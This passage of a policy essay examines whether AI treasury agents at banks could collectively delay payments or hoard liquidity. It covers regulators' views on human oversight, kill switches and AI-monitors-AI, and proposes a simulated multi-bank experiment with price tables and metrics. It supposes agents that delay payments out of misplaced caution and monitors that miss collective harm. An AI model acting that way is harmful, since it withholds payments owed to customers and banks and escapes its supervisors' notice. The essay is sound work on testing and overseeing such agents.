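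Audit logs could do more than either. If an agent recorded when a customer ordered each payment, when it sent the payment and why it waited, a supervisor could tell deliberate delays from late orders. Researchers using payment data have never been able to do this. The supervisor would have to compare logs from many banks, because each bank's log might look reasonable on its own.

In 2026, Breeden told the Sintra forum that having a human in the loop for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", Computer Weekly reported. Seers (2026) describes this as a change, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

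The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed twelve practices for firms that adopt AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists clear accountability, risk assessment and human oversight among them. The Board also accepts that human review has limits at scale and suggests using AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A monitor that checked one bank's agent against that bank's own goals would miss collective delay for the same reason a cash manager would.

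EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders using a few models trained on overlapping data could respond alike to news, and that agents could speed up bank runs. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions.

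Similar behaviour isn't always harmful. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which every AI trader used the same model. As these traders replaced ones that bought and sold at random, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. Acting alike helped because the agents were all correcting the same error.

The Bank of England has come closest to describing the problem treasury agents might cause. Its Financial Policy Committee said in November 2026 that autonomous agents could increase pressure on liquidity even when each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee considers the use of such agents in critical financial functions limited so far. In a survey published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that supported human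 decisions, 46 per cent had agents that could act within set limits, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so the figures for bank treasuries may differ.

Breeden also mentioned kill switches that would halt trading if agents malfunctioned. A switch for treasury agents would need a fallback that kept sending payments, because simply stopping an agent would leave every payment in its queue unsent, which is the harm the switch is supposed to prevent. The fallback could, for example, send payments in order of arrival for as long as the bank had money. Staff would need enough practice to then take over.

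### An experiment with treasury agents

The Bank of England and the BIS Innovation Hub are studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a project called Logos. Even a small experiment of this kind could show whether treasury agents delay payments.

Five banks could each owe every other bank $1 a day. With equal payments, the thresholds from the two-bank game still apply. Each agent would decide how much liquidity to obtain and when to send each payment. Its only instruction would be to keep its own bank's costs low over the whole experiment. The instructions shouldn't mention prudence or hoarding, since mentioning either could produce the behaviour under study.

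Each group would play under one of five sets of prices, with delay always costing 2 cents:

| Price of liquidity | What selfish agents should do on a single day |
|---|---|
| Free | Pay early |
| Collateral at 1 per period | Pay early |
| Collateral at 5 per period | Wait |
| Overdraft fee of 3 | Match the others; paying early is risk-dominant |
| Overdraft fee of 5 | Match the others; waiting is risk-dominant |

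Agents never gain by waiting in the first two rows, so delay there would reveal misplaced caution. In the third, delay on a single day would only confirm that the agents can work out their own interest. The two fee games would be the most informative, because theory allows either outcome. Another version, in which banks pay for collateral once at the opening and may face urgent payments, would test whether agents post too little collateral or hold money back as a precaution.

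A run could last 60 business days, and the agents wouldn't know which day was the last. Only some groups would see the record of earlier days, to test whether repeated dealings make a difference. Some groups would be five copies of one model, and others would mix several models. Agents that learn should be trained separately before they join, as they would be in practice.

In half of the groups, each bank would have a 5 per cent chance of an outage each morning. That is far below the 40 per cent at which waiting becomes worthwhile under a fee of 5, so a group that began to delay payments after an outage and never recovered would have overreacted. Half of the groups would also have a queue that offsets payments.

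The researchers would measure three things. The first is the liquidity posted per dollar of payments. The second is delay weighted by value, which is

sum of (value × time held) / sum of (value × longest possible time held),

counted from the moment the customer orders the payment. The third is how much more the group spends than a planner would who made every bank's decisions to minimise their total cost. The planner must know only what the agents together know at each moment, or the comparison will blame them for failing to predict the future.

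High costs alone wouldn't show why a group delayed, so the researchers could rerun the last ten days with one agent replaced by a program that always pays early. If that bank's costs rise, the group was in an equilibrium, but if they fall, the original agent was making a mistake.

Groups of people should play the same games with the same information and pay that depends on their costs. Otherwise, a high rate of delay among agents could simply mean that the game was hard. Students would allow a comparison with earlier experiments, but cash managers would be better because they would bring their customs.

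The number of groups matters more than the number of days, because a group tends to settle on one pattern and keep to it. If half of 100 groups end up delaying, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 30 groups it is 18, and with five it is 44. At three decisions a day, 100 groups of five agents would make 90,000 decisions in each version of the game. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 in their whole study, so testing a few versions at a time would be feasible.

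A payment system could later use the experiment as an entry test. Before a bank let its agent release real payments, the operator would simulate several months of trading payments between that agent and the ones other members already used. It would repeat the test whenever a supplier updated the model. The operator could use the same simulator to test whether a standard contract or a different objective reduced delay, before any bank had to adopt one.
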